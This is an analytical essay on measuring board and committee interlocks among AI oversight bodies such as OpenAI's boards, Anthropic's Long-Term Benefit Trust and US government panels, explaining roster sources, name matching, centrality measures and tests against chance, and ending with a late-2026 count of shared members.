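Analysts of company boards often keep only voting directors. In AI oversight, that would remove some links that people created deliberately, such as the SSC chair's observer role at OpenAI Group's board meetings. It would also remove a link between OpenAI and Microsoft, then its largest investor, which had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board from late 2023 until July 2024.

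Including observers without labelling them can make people without a vote look like voting members. Miles, Lemley and Van Loo (2025), in *Anticompetitive Directors*, studied how often American companies share directors with their competitors, using data from PitchBook, a commercial database whose board lists include advisers and observers as well as directors. Some of the interlocks they counted may therefore depend on people who had no vote at one or both companies.

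People without a vote can still matter. Miles and colleagues cite work by Mark Lemley and Matthew Wansley on large companies that fund start-ups and place their own employees on the start-ups' boards. Even as advisers, those employees can steer a start-up away from competing with the funder and pass information back to it. Labelling each person's role lets a reader count all the links, or only those where the shared person has a vote on both bodies.

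Dates matter because two bodies share a member only while that person belongs to both. The length of an interlock is the earlier of the two leaving dates minus the later of the two joining dates. If the result is negative, there was no interlock.

*Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the LTBT in August 2026 to become an Anthropic executive, and that Stubbs joined the trust in October. An undated list of that year's trustees would wrongly suggest that the two served together. Combined with a similar list of executives, it would also show Cuéllar in both roles at once, which would look like a serious breach of the trust's independence from management.

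Another trustee, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, joined in July and so did serve alongside Cuéllar. But because only the months are known, their time together could have lasted from a day to two months. The roster should therefore show how precise each date is. Where nobody has announced a departure, the analyst should enter the last date on which a source placed the person in the seat, rather than assume they are still there.

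### Boards and their committees

The analyst also has to decide whether to count a board and its committee, or a parent company and its subsidiary, as one body or two. Research on companies supports merging them. Garcia-Bernardo and Takes built a network of Swedish companies from the commercial database Orbis and found that most of the links were administrative ties inside corporate groups (*The Effects of Data Quality on the Analysis of Corporate Board Interlock Networks*, 2016).

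They cleaned the network in two rounds. They began by merging companies that had exactly the same directors and no difference in controlling owner. They then merged companies that had similar boards and similar positions in the network. To compare two boards, A and B, they used the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of people on both boards divided by the number on at least one:

*J*(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

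A score of 0.5 or more counted as similar. The two rounds cut the number of links from 1,050,907 to 139,173, and the average number of ties per company from 22.2 to 5.5. The uncleaned data also exaggerated how far information would travel. In simulations starting from one random company, information reached 74 percent of the original network but 63 percent of the cleaned one.

Merging bodies in the same way would be a mistake for OpenAI. If the Foundation's board has eight members and four of them make up the SSC, the two bodies have a Jaccard similarity of 4/8, or 0.5, which is high enough to count as similar. But merging them would hide the rule that keeps the SSC's chair off the Group's board. Any Foundation director with a seat on the Group's board would also seem to connect the safety reviewers to the company they review, even if that director had never served on the SSC.

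Treating the board and the SSC as unrelated would also be misleading. A committee takes its members from its board, so the four people they share are not evidence of how the two bodies came to be linked. The best course is to keep both, record that the SSC is part of the board, and leave the tie between them out of the count of interlocks.

Corporate groups distort some studies much less than others. When Miles and colleagues removed every majority-owned subsidiary from their sample of best-documented companies, the share of companies with an interlock fell only from 13.4 to 12.9 percent. They were counting links between competitors, and few companies compete with their own subsidiaries.

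### Where the rosters come from

No single source covers all the oversight bodies, and the sources differ in how quickly they reflect a change.

Publicly traded companies in the United States leave the best records, in their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The annual proxy statement, sent to shareholders before their yearly meeting, lists the directors and the members of the main board committees. It also lists each director's jobs and other public-company directorships over the previous five years. When a director resigns or the board appoints a new one, the company generally has four business days to report it on a Form 8-K. A company that is about to list its shares describes its directors in a registration statement, such as Anthropic's Form S-1, which has a section on management.

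Companies usually don't have to name advisers or observers in these filings. The LTBT's trustees are not Anthropic directors, so the four-day rule doesn't apply to changes among them either. Private companies file much less. One that raises money from investors usually has to file a short notice, Form D, within 15 days of the first sale. The form names the executives and directors, but a company that isn't raising money has no reason to file another.

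Most sizeable US nonprofits file a public annual tax return, Form 990, which is a useful source on the OpenAI Foundation and on evaluators such as METR. The form lists everyone who was a director, trustee or officer at any point in the year, along with their pay and average weekly hours. The hours give a rough idea of how much contact a member had with the body. But filers don't have to give the dates when people joined and left, and the form leaves out most advisers. The return for 2025 was due in May 2026, or November with an extension, so a director who joined in January 2025 might first appear 22 months later.

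For government panels such as PCAST, the best source is the General Services Administration's federal advisory committee database. It lists members with their affiliations, start and end dates, and the capacity in which they serve, for instance as an expert or as the representative of an interest group. Agencies review their entries once a year, after the fiscal year ends in September, so an analyst should check recent changes against the committee's own website. The database omits groups that the advisory committee law doesn't cover, including those made up entirely of federal officials. It also omits CAISI's staff, because an agency's employees are not an advisory committee.

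British companies must report a director's appointment or departure to the public register, Companies House, within 14 days. The register gives both dates. It also gives the director's month and year of birth, which makes it much easier to tell namesakes apart. However, one person can have several entries if their details vary between filings. The register covers only a company's legal directors and other registered officers, not its advisory councils or safety committees. Britain's AI Security Institute has no entry because it is part of a government department.

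The European Commission's register of expert groups distinguishes four types of member: individuals who serve in a personal capacity, individuals who represent a common interest, organisations, and public authorities. For organisations, the register usually doesn't list the person who attends. Someone who attends two groups on behalf of a trade association may therefore be missing from both rosters, though their name sometimes appears in the minutes. Each Commission department maintains the entries for its own groups, so delays in updating them vary.

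Companies' own announcements are often the fastest source, but they cover arrivals better than departures. When Jay Kreps resigned from Anthropic's board in May 2026, the source loops found was his own LinkedIn post. Anthropic had announced Chris Liddell's appointment to the board without saying who appointed him, and loops inferred by elimination that it was the LTBT. The inference is sound, but a roster should mark it as an inference. Filings can later confirm or correct such entries.

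Some bodies publish no roster. Kahn reports that Stubbs is also a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology. Aftergood (2006) explained in *The Secret History of the JASONs* that the group does not publicise its membership and holds closed meetings. According to an undated account from the Nautilus Institute, professors who belong to JASON rarely mention their membership. The group's size is also unclear. The Nautilus Institute puts it at 50-odd, while Aftergood describes 36 members as roughly half of the total.

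JASON has no formal role in overseeing AI developers, so it belongs outside the core list. If an analyst includes it, the link to the LTBT through Stubbs may not be the only one, since other trustees or government advisers could also be members without anyone outside knowing. Links can be missed in the same way for any body with a hidden or partial roster, so finding none is not evidence that the body is separate from the others.

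### Why private developers are the weak point

*Anticompetitive Directors* gives the best measure of how many interlocks an incomplete roster can hide. Earlier studies of competitors that share directors covered only publicly traded companies. Miles and colleagues used PitchBook to study 75,028 public and private companies with an office in North America.

PitchBook's lists of directors had large gaps. They named an average of 3.5 directors per company, whereas the average publicly traded company has 10.8 and even small ones have 7.9. Miles and colleagues therefore repeated their count for companies with at least three known directors, and again for those with at least five. They counted both competitors that shared a director and competitors whose boards each included a different person from the same investment firm.

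| Known directors | Companies | Average number known | Share with at least one link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 75,028 | 3.5 | 5.4% |
| 3 or more | 38,902 | 5.5 | 9.1% |
| 5 or more | 21,294 | 7.3 | 13.4% |

Companies with at least five known directors made up 28 percent of the sample but 71 percent of the companies with a link. Miles and colleagues conclude that their totals are minimums. Missing names probably explain much of the difference, but companies with longer lists of directors may also be larger, or have more investors, and so have more links to find.

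Gaps in rosters hide many interlocks because an analyst can detect one only if the shared member appears on both rosters. If each roster lists 3.5 of 7.9 directors, or 44 percent, and the missing names are random, the chance that a particular shared director appears on both is 0.44 × 0.44, or about 20 percent. In practice, the chance is probably higher for well-known people, who tend to appear on every list, while the least prominent shared members are the easiest to miss.

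Gaps in the data can also make private companies look more independent than public ones. In the full sample, nearly 9 percent of public companies had a link to a competitor, compared with 4.6 percent of private ones. Most of that difference disappeared among companies with at least five known directors, where the figures were 14.7 and 12.7 percent. An analyst who finds fewer interlocks at a private AI developer than at a public one should therefore compare how complete the two rosters are before looking for other explanations.

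Switching to another commercial database may not help much. *The relevance of higher-order ties* (2024), a study of a board network, describes its source's data as better for large economies and major corporations, but only moderate for North American boards. Garcia-Bernardo and Takes found irregularities in Orbis's coverage of companies in the United States, Canada and Australia, which they blamed on lax reporting requirements. These weaknesses matter here because many of the leading AI developers are American.

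There are few enough AI oversight bodies that an analyst can fill many of the gaps in their rosters by hand and mark those that remain. For each body, the roster should give the number of seats its charter or rules provide for, the number for which the analyst has names, and the number known to be vacant. A trust with five seats, four named trustees and one confirmed vacancy has a complete roster, while a council that has announced "about a dozen" members and named four has an incomplete one.

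The employer column is important for private companies too. Among the best-documented companies, 8.1 percent had a director who also sat on a competitor's board, while 9.9 percent were linked to a competitor by two people from the same investment firm. A search for shared names alone would have missed the second, more common kind of link.

### Matching the names

Once the rosters are as complete as they can be, the analyst has to decide which rows refer to the same person. Garcia-Bernardo and Takes say that combining Orbis's sources produced errors partly because Orbis had no unique identifiers for companies or directors. AI oversight rosters have the same problem because they come from different countries and kinds of body. The usual procedure for matching names has four steps.

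The analyst normalises the names by splitting each into first, middle and last name fields and removing titles, accents and differences in capitalisation, so "Cuéllar" becomes "Cuellar". A table of short forms links "Chris" to "Christopher", so that "Dr Christopher Stubbs" can be compared with "Chris Stubbs". The analyst should keep the original spelling in the file, since an accent or middle initial can help tell two people apart later.

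Comparing every row in a file of 300 memberships with every other means checking 44,850 pairs. To reduce the work, analysts sort the rows into blocks, such as all those with the same surname, and compare only within each block. If the 300 rows fall into 60 blocks of five, 600 pairs remain. If a person changed surname, their rows would fall into different blocks and never be compared, so it's worth doing a second pass with a different rule, such as the same first name and employer.

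The analyst scores each remaining pair of rows on how well their details agree. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published the standard method in 1969. For each detail, let *m* be the probability that two rows agree if they refer to the same person, and *u* the probability if they refer to different people. Agreement adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the score, and disagreement adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative.

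In an invented example, *m* is 0.98 for every detail. A match on a surname held by one person in 100 adds 6.6 to the score, while a match on a surname held by one in 10,000 adds 13.3. A match on month and year of birth, which two different people would share by chance 1 time in 480, adds 8.9. Two rows with the common surname and the same birth month and year therefore score 15.5, more than the 13.3 for two rows that share only the rare surname. A mismatch on month and year of birth subtracts 5.6. The analyst accepts pairs above one threshold, rejects those below another and sets the rest aside.

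**Manual checks.** A person needs to review every pair that falls between a clear match and a clear non-match and, in a network this small, every accepted match that creates an interlock. The best evidence is a biography from one body that mentions the seat on the other. Failing that, the analyst should look for two independent details that agree, such as career history and date of birth, and ask the bodies if any doubt remains.

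An official identification number makes most of this name matching unnecessary. In India, every company director has a Director Identification Number, which Sancheti, Karlapalem and Vemuri (2026) used to map directors in *Who Sits Where?*. Their program starts at one company's page on a public website, collects the names and numbers of its directors, opens each director's page to find their other companies, and does the same for those companies, skipping pages it has already visited. Starting from one large conglomerate, it collected 54,216 directors, 87,187 companies and 299,970 links between them. Comparing every pair of those directors by name would have taken about 1.5 billion comparisons.

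The system relies on official numbers, so it doesn't test name matching, and Sancheti and colleagues report no error rate. A good identifier also leaves other problems with rosters unsolved. The website lists past directors along with current ones, and the program collects both, so two companies may appear to share a director who left one before joining the other. The program can also reach only companies with some connection to its starting point. In the resulting data, 58.6 percent of directors had seats at two or more companies, but that figure doesn't represent Indian directors in general, because the search was bound to favour well-connected ones.

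Sancheti and colleagues found that at least two directors had the same surname in 30 percent of the companies they analysed. They caution that this may reflect a shared community, caste or naming custom instead of a family tie. A scoring system that gives every surname the same weight will therefore make more false matches in some populations than in others.

Analysts who match by name should measure their errors. To estimate the share of accepted matches that are false, they can check a random sample against independent sources. To estimate how many true matches they missed, they can compile a separate list of people known to hold two seats and count how many the procedure failed to find.

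### How one false match changes a small network

An invented example has six bodies: a developer's safety committee, a controlling trust, a government panel, a testing agency, an outside evaluator and an advisory council. One person sits on both the committee and the trust, and another sits on both the panel and the evaluator's board. There are no other interlocks. The trust also has a member called David Chen, a lawyer, and the panel has a different David Chen, an engineer. If the analyst treats them as one person, the network gains a false tie between the trust and the panel, which joins two separate pairs into a chain of four bodies.

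| Measure | Two David Chens | One David Chen, by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Interlocks | 2 | 3 |
| Bodies in the largest connected group | 2 | 4 |
| Pairs with a direct or indirect connection | 2 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| Most interlocks at any one body | 1 | 2 |

One mistake adds a single interlock but triples the number of connected pairs, because it joins two separate pairs into a chain that runs from the developer's committee, through the trust and the panel, to the evaluator. The trust and the panel become the most central bodies in the network. The non-existent David Chen becomes the only link between the company's overseers and the government's, so a reporter looking for conflicts of interest would probably investigate him first.

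Merging two people who share a name creates false interlocks, and the number grows with the seats they hold. If one has *a* seats and the other has *b*, all at different bodies, the merger creates *a* × *b* false interlocks. Two people with two and three seats would produce six.

Shared names are likely enough to plan for. A network of 300 people contains 44,850 pairs, so if one pair of strangers in 100,000 shares a full name, the analyst should expect about 0.45 pairs of namesakes, or roughly one pair for every two networks of that size. The rate would be higher in a network with many common names. The analyst can also make the reverse error and miss a true match. If the person who sits on both the committee and the trust is listed as "Elizabeth" on one roster and "Liz" on the other, failing to connect the two entries removes half of the network's real interlocks.

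## Computing the overlaps and testing them against chance

Once an analyst has matched the names, counting shared members is simple arithmetic. Interpreting the counts is harder because large bodies share members more often than small ones, and experts in a small field will serve together on several bodies even if nobody plans it.

An invented example with six people and four bodies is small enough to check by hand. The members of a developer's safety committee are *a*, *b* and *c*, and the members of the developer's board are *b*, *c*, *d* and *e*. A government advisory panel has members *a*, *e* and *f*, and an outside evaluator's governing body has members *c* and *f*.

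### Counting shared members with a matrix

*The Duality of Persons and Groups* (Breiger, 1974) showed how to get every overlap from a single matrix, here called B. B has a row for each person and a column for each body, with a 1 if the person has a seat on that body and a 0 if not.

| Person | Committee | Board | Panel | Evaluator | Seats held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
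| *b* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| *c* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| *d* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *e* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| *f* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Members | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 12 |

To find how many members the committee and the board share, multiply their entries in each row and add up the results. Only *b* and *c* have a 1 in both columns, so the answer is 2. In symbols, the overlap between bodies *i* and *j* is

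(BᵀB)*ᵢⱼ* = Σ*ₚ* B*ₚᵢ* B*ₚⱼ*

where Bᵀ is B with its rows and columns swapped, and the sum runs over every person *p*. Multiplying Bᵀ by B does this for all the pairs at once.

| | Committee | Board | Panel | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Board | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Panel | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Evaluator | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The diagonal gives the size of each body, since a body shares all its members with itself. Multiplying in the other order, BBᵀ, gives the number of bodies each pair of people shares, with each person's number of seats on the diagonal. Breiger pointed out that the two diagonals always have the same total, here 12, which is a quick check on the arithmetic.

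All six pairs of bodies share at least one person, so the projection looks fully connected, but much of this depends on *c*. Without *c*, the evaluator would share no one with the committee or the board, and the committee and the board would share one person instead of two. By the formula given earlier, a person on *k* bodies creates *k*(*k* − 1)/2 links, so *c*, who sits on three, creates three. Four other people create one each, and *d*, who sits on only one body, creates none. The total is seven links across six pairs because *b* and *c* both connect the committee to the board.

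A table like B holds for only one date and one definition of a seat. If it counted only voting members and *c* attended the evaluator's meetings as an observer, it would show no link between the evaluator and either of the company's bodies.

Raw counts of shared members tend to be higher for large bodies. One way to correct for this is the Jaccard similarity, used in the previous section to compare company boards. The committee and the board share two of the five people who sit on either body, so their score is 2/5, or 0.4. The other pairs score between 1/6 and 1/4.

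The Jaccard index treats both bodies alike, so it can hide differences in how much of each body the shared members make up. Two of the committee's three members sit on the board, so directors of the company form a majority of the committee that supervises its safety. The same two people make up only half of the board. Both fractions are worth reporting alongside the index.

Two shared members may also matter more than twice as much as one, because they already know each other's views. In *Decision making dynamics in corporate boards*, Battiston, Bonabeau and Weisbuch examined 821 boards from the 1999 Fortune 1000, the largest US companies by revenue. On 321 of them, at least two directors also served together on an outside board. The researchers then simulated votes on a proposal by the chief executive. In one version, directors took turns surveying their colleagues' opinions, gave more weight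 to colleagues they also met elsewhere, and usually adopted the view with more weight behind it.

When a simulated board began evenly split and the directors with outside ties all favoured the proposal, about 40 percent of the boards with such ties had at least a 75 percent chance of approving it. This is partly because the chief executive had a vote and never changed sides. The model assumes that directors who meet elsewhere influence each other more, so its results aren't evidence that they do. The results show how far a small group could sway a divided board if the assumption is right. In the invented case, *b* and *c* hold two of the board's four votes, so if they agree they need only one more for a majority.

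Very large bodies can hide the groups in a map of people. Breiger reanalysed a classic study of 18 women who attended 14 social events. About 91 percent of the possible pairs of women had attended at least one event together, so their social circles were hard to distinguish. Breiger removed the four events that shared guests with every other event, and the figure fell to 30 percent. The two cliques that earlier researchers had described then appeared, each with one extra woman. A summit with hundreds of participants would similarly obscure the groups in a map of AI overseers, so an analyst who includes one should also run the analysis without it.

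### What centrality measures mean for oversight

Centrality measures summarise how well placed a person or body is in a network. *Centrality in affiliation networks* (Faust, 1997) reviews several of them for networks of people and groups. The simplest is degree, the number of direct links. In a two-mode network, a person's degree is the number of seats they hold, and a body's degree is the number of members it has. In a projection of bodies, a body's degree is the number of other bodies it shares a member with.

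A person with a high degree hears from many bodies but has less time for each and more roles that could conflict. A body with a high degree in the projection has many possible sources of information about what other bodies are doing, but it may find it harder to form an independent view.

Betweenness measures how often a person or body lies on the shortest path between two others. For each pair, take the share of their shortest paths that pass through node *i*, then add up the shares:

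betweenness(*i*) = Σ (shortest paths between the pair that pass through *i*) / (all shortest paths between the pair)

A body with high betweenness could pass information between bodies that share no members. If a government panel were the only link between a developer's committee and an evaluator, anything the committee learned from the evaluator through shared members would have to pass through the panel. This assumes members are free to repeat what they hear.

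In the invented case, degree and betweenness don't distinguish the four bodies in the projection. Each body is linked to the other three, so all have a degree of 3 and, because no path needs a go-between, a betweenness of 0. In Faust's example with six people and three groups, the groups also tied in the projection, but in the two-mode network two had a betweenness of 10.5 and the third had 4. Calculating betweenness on the two-mode network also separates the four bodies here.

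| Body | Members | Links in projection | Two-mode betweenness | Two-mode betweenness if *d* leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 4 | 3 | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| Panel | 3 | 3 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| Committee | 3 | 3 | 6.2 | 5.5 |
| Evaluator | 2 | 3 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

The board's lead is misleading because eight of its 13.5 points come from *d*, who sits on no other body. Every path between *d* and the other five people or three bodies goes through the board, and Faust explains that a body scores a full point for each of these pairs. If *d* resigned, no interlock would change, but the panel would move into first place and the board would tie with the committee.

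Among the people, *c* scores 9.0, *e* is next at 4.75, and *d* scores 0. This ranking is more informative because *c* does hold the network together.

Comparing people with bodies needs another adjustment, because a person can have at most as many links as there are bodies, and a body at most as many as there are people. Borgatti and Everett (1997), in *Network analysis of 2-mode data*, therefore recommend dividing each degree by the size of the opposite group. The board has four links and *c* has three, but *c* ranks higher after the adjustment because it sits on three of the four bodies (75 percent), while the board includes four of the six people (67 percent).

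Many studies of company boards use eigenvector centrality, in which a body scores highly if its members do, and members score highly if their bodies do. With the board's score set to 1, the committee scores 0.83, the panel 0.62 and the evaluator 0.51. The committee now ranks above the panel because it shares two people with the top-scoring board. Both rankings are valid, but they measure different things, so an analyst should choose the measure before seeing which body comes first.

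### Why rankings are fragile in a small network

Centrality works better in large, sparse networks. Graham (2019), in *Network Data*, reports that companies in the S&P 1500 each shared a director with four others on average in 2016, and that more than 80 percent belonged to one connected group. Because each company has so few direct links, it can matter a great deal which company lies between two others. A network of a dozen oversight bodies has only 66 possible pairs, and a single appointment can change the overlap in several of them.

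Research suggests that network measures tolerate data errors fairly well in large networks. Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt (2006), in *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data*, added and deleted nodes and links at random in random networks, and found that accuracy fell smoothly and predictably as errors increased. Lucchese, in a thesis on board interlocks, tested 15 kinds of data error on six networks and found that most left the networks very similar to the originals. The errors affected degree far less than betweenness.

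Errors in AI rosters aren't random, though. They are concentrated in private bodies and among less prominent members, and a small network has few correct entries to outweigh them. If the analyst had missed *c* altogether, the projection would show the panel as the evaluator's only link to the other bodies, and the panel's betweenness would rise from 0 to 2 while the others stayed at 0. A reader might conclude that the government controlled the flow of information from the evaluator to the company, even though *c* connects them directly.

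A body's centrality also depends on which bodies the network includes. Takes and Heemskerk (2016) mapped about 400,000 companies with 1.7 million links in *Centrality in the Global Network of Corporate Control*, and pointed out that a company can be central in its own country but peripheral worldwide. Similarly, a body central among American overseers may look marginal once British and European ones are added.

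A central position also does not reliably bring better results. In the research that Takes and Heemskerk review, companies with well-connected boards tend to perform better in the United States and Britain, but a study of Germany suggests the opposite. An analyst of AI oversight has even less basis for treating centrality as a measure of power.

For a dozen bodies, a labelled drawing of the two-mode network is usually more useful than a ranking. If the analyst publishes a ranking anyway, a simple check is to recalculate it leaving out each person in turn, and then each body. If the same body always comes first, that is some evidence that it is central. If the order keeps changing, the analyst should drop the ranking and name the people who link the bodies.

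### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two bodies may share a member just because both need the same rare expertise. Suppose the first has *s* members and the second has *t*, each chosen independently at random from the same pool of *N* eligible people. Each member of the first body then has a *t*/*N* chance of also sitting on the second, so the expected number of shared members, or chance overlap, is *st*/*N*.

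The probability of sharing at least one member follows from counting the ways to share none. To avoid everyone on the body with *s* members, the other must choose all its *t* members from the remaining *N* − *s* people. Writing C(*x*, *y*) for the number of ways to choose *y* people from *x*, it can do this in C(*N* − *s*, *t*) ways, out of C(*N*, *t*) possible choices. So

P(at least one shared member) = 1 − C(*N* − *s*, *t*) / C(*N*, *t*)

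The table gives the results for a body of five and a body of 10.

| Eligible people | Chance overlap | Probability of at least one shared member | Probability of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 | 69% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 42% | 8% |
| 200 | 0.25 | 23% | 2% |
| 500 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 5% | 0.1% |

Whether an overlap is statistically significant depends on how many people are qualified to serve, which rosters don't show. If only 50 people are qualified, an analyst should expect one shared member. One shared member is still unremarkable in a pool of 200, and meets the usual 5 percent threshold for significance only when the pool reaches about 1,000. Two shared members are significant in a pool of 200 but not in a pool of 100.

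An analyst can at least set limits on the size of the pool of possible members. A low estimate would include only people who already hold a seat on a comparable body. A high estimate would include everyone who meets the written requirements, such as having relevant expertise and no financial stake in the developer. The exact size doesn't matter if both estimates lead to the same conclusion, but if they don't, the analyst can only report the range of results.

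Two bodies rarely have exactly the same pool. A government panel may require citizenship, while a company's committee may want experience of running a large organisation. If the pools contain *N*₁ and *N*₂ people, and *M* people are in both, the chance overlap becomes *stM*/(*N*₁*N*₂). With two pools of 100 that have only 20 people in common, bodies of five and 10 should share 0.1 members on average, compared with 0.5 if the pools were identical, so an overlap that looks ordinary under the simple formula may be surprising.

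Unequal fame works in the other direction, because selectors tend to choose the same well-known people. Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, derive a correction for networks with few links:

chance overlap ≈ (*st*/*N*)(1 + *ρ*)

Here *ρ* measures how unevenly the links are spread, which in this setting means the variance of people's expected number of seats divided by the square of the average. If 20 sought-after people in a pool of 200 can expect to get half the seats, *ρ* is about 1.8, and the chance overlap between the bodies of five and 10 members rises from 0.25 to 0.69. A few such people can thus produce nearly as much overlap as a much smaller pool would.

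In the invented case, the result for the committee and board depends heavily on the size of the pool. If the six people on the rosters are the whole pool, the overlap expected by chance is 3 × 4 / 6 = 2, the same as the number observed, and the probability of sharing at least two members by chance is 80 percent. If there are 60 eligible people, most of whom have no seat anywhere, the expected overlap is 0.2 and the probability falls to 1 percent. This matters when analysts use standard software, which often takes the pool to be everyone in the table and so leaves out qualified people whom nobody appointed.

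### Shuffling the seats

Another approach compares the real network with shuffled versions of itself, which avoids guessing at the pool. A null model is a rule for producing these shuffled versions. The strictest common one keeps the size of every body and the number of seats each person holds, and randomises only who sits where. Neal, Domagalski and Sagan (2021) call this the fixed degree sequence model in *Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model for Extracting the Backbone*.

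A fast way to shuffle is the "curveball" algorithm, which repeatedly trades members between two bodies. Suppose a committee has members {*a*, *b*, *c*} and a panel has {*a*, *e*, *f*}. Person *a* belongs to both and keeps both seats. The program pools the other four people and randomly assigns two to each body. Both bodies still have three members, and everyone has as many seats as before. After many such trades between different pairs of bodies, the program counts the overlaps, then starts shuffling again. The *p*-value for two bodies is the share of shuffled networks in which they have at least as many members in common as they really do, which is the probability of getting such a result by chance under the null model. *backbone* (2019) describes free software that runs this test.

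The invented case is small enough that we can count every possibility instead of shuffling. There are 584 ways to fill the table while keeping all its row and column totals. The committee and the board share at least two members in 364 of them, or 62 percent, so their overlap of two is not unusual. They share three members, the maximum possible, in 46 of the tables, or 8 percent. Even that overlap would miss the 5 percent threshold, so testing these two bodies could not have produced a significant result.

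The test can show that two particular bodies share more members than expected, given how many seats each person holds, but it can't show that oversight bodies as a whole share too many. The number of links a person creates depends only on how many seats they hold, so keeping everyone's number of seats fixed also fixes the total number of links in the network, which is seven in each of the 584 tables. To judge whether that total is too high, an analyst needs an estimate of the pool or a comparison with another field.

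Small differences between null models can change whether an overlap counts as significant. Neal and colleagues give an example from research that links cities when the same firms have offices in both. Milan and Paris shared 26 firms. A null model that fixed the number of offices exactly for every firm and city gave a *p*-value of 0.0033. One that fixed those numbers only on average, and is much faster to compute, gave 0.0275. The cut-off was 0.025, so the link was significant only under the first model.

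Catalano and Mantegna compared four null models on data about genes, trade and recipes, using the strictest as the benchmark. In the trade data, which linked countries that exported the same products, the benchmark found 672 significant links. The simple random-draw formula found the same 672 and 860 more, because it does not account for some products having many more exporters than others. In the recipe data, where the equivalent numbers varied much less, the formula found no extra links but missed 80 of the benchmark's 373. Applying the formula to oversight bodies involves a similar simplification, because it does not account for some people holding more seats than others.

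### How much clustering chance can explain

The best-known use of a null model on company boards is by Newman, Strogatz and Watts (2001), in *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications*. They had 1999 data on 914 of the Fortune 1000 boards and wanted to know whether directors clustered more than chance would produce. Their measure, the clustering coefficient, is the fraction of cases in which two people who each serve with a third also serve with each other:

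*C* = 3 × (number of triangles) / (number of connected triples)

A triangle is three people who have all served with one another. A connected triple is three people, at least one of whom has served with both of the others.

Their random model kept the real distributions of board sizes and of seats per director. It predicted a clustering coefficient of 0.590 (actual 0.588) and an average of 14.53 fellow directors per director (actual 14.44). The apparent cliquishness came from the boards themselves, because everyone on a board serves with everyone else on it. One board of 10 creates 120 triangles even if none of its members sits on a second board. A finding that AI overseers form tight clusters would mean little unless the clustering exceeded what their committees produce automatically.

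The same model did worse at predicting how many other boards each board was linked to. More boards than it predicted had very few or very many interlocks, and fewer fell in between. Newman and colleagues suspected that "big-shots work with other big-shots", and the data supported them. Directors who sat on more boards tended to have colleagues who also sat on more boards, a pattern that chance could not explain even though it could explain the clustering.

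Other networks departed further from the model. The actual clustering coefficient was 0.199 among film actors, where the model predicted 0.084, and 0.452 among physicists who wrote papers together, where it predicted 0.192. Newman and colleagues suggest that scientists may introduce their collaborators to one another. They recommend using the random network as a baseline, because departures from it reveal something about how people choose each other.

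### When to report a count without a test

A significance test can show that an overlap would be unlikely under a particular null model, but many questions about oversight don't depend on that. If *c* votes on the safety committee and also helps to run the evaluator that tests the company's models, *c* has two roles that may conflict, even if half of all similar bodies would share a member by chance. In such a case, the analyst should report the names, seats and dates and omit the *p*-value.

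Testing an overlap against chance also makes no sense when a rule creates it, as with a board and its own committee or an ex officio seat. These links should appear on the map with a label but be left out of the test.

Twelve bodies form 66 pairs, so a 5 percent threshold would flag about three of them if every overlap were due to chance and each test had exactly a 5 percent false-positive rate. The Bonferroni correction, which Catalano and Mantegna use, divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving about 0.00076. Bodies of five and 10 drawn from a pool of 200 would then have to share four members to pass. Three shared members would give a p-value of 0.00087, just above the threshold, although most readers would consider three out of five a serious overlap. An analyst who relied on the corrected test might report no significant results and give readers the impression that there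 was no serious overlap.

Tests against chance are more useful for hundreds of bodies with comparable seats and well-documented members, such as the full set of US federal advisory committees, where an analyst can use them to pick out the few pairs that deserve a closer look. For a dozen AI oversight bodies, it is better to report the number of shared members for each pair, the sizes of both bodies, and the overlap expected by chance if members were drawn from a small pool or a large one.

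## Who sits on several AI oversight bodies in late 2026

In late 2026, most of the interlocks among the main AI oversight bodies were inside OpenAI. Public rosters showed only one person connecting a developer's safety committee to a government testing agency. Nobody on Anthropic's board or its trust sat on any of the other bodies.

The table covers 11 bodies, based on the latest roster or announcement for each. The last column counts people who also hold any type of seat, including observer or adviser, on at least one other body in the table.

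| Body | Members | Date of roster | Members shared with another body |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board | 11 | September 2026 | 11 |
| OpenAI Group board | 9 directors, 2 observers | September 2026 | 11 |
| SSC | 5 | September 2026 | 5 |
| Anthropic board | 6, with 1 vacancy | October 2026 | 0 |
| LTBT | 4, with 1 vacancy | October 2026 | 0 |
| Boards of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | 10 to 15 each | Annual proxy statements | Alphabet 1, Microsoft 0, Meta 2 |
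| PCAST | 13, plus 2 co-chairs | March 2026 | 3 |
| CAISI | No full public list | September 2026 | At least 1 |
| California's expert advisers | 4 | September 2026 | 0 |

PCAST's roster is the oldest, and the White House promised more members, up to a limit of 24, in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*. Anthropic's figures are probably still right, since its *Announcements* page shows no new director or trustee between the S-1 filing in October and 10 November. But older announcements can mislead. When Anthropic introduced Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, as a director, it listed a seven-member board that included Jay Kreps, who resigned in May.

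The 14 people with more than one seat create 27 links between bodies, 21 of them among OpenAI's two boards and its safety committee (SSC). Five of those 21 exist only because the SSC draws its members from the Foundation's board, so they don't count as interlocks. The remaining 22 of the 27 links connect seven of the other 54 pairs of bodies.

OpenAI Group, Anthropic, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta compete with each other, so the law keeps them from sharing directors. Ten of the pairs without a link are pairs of these companies. The lack of links suggests that they comply with the law, but they may still be close in other ways.

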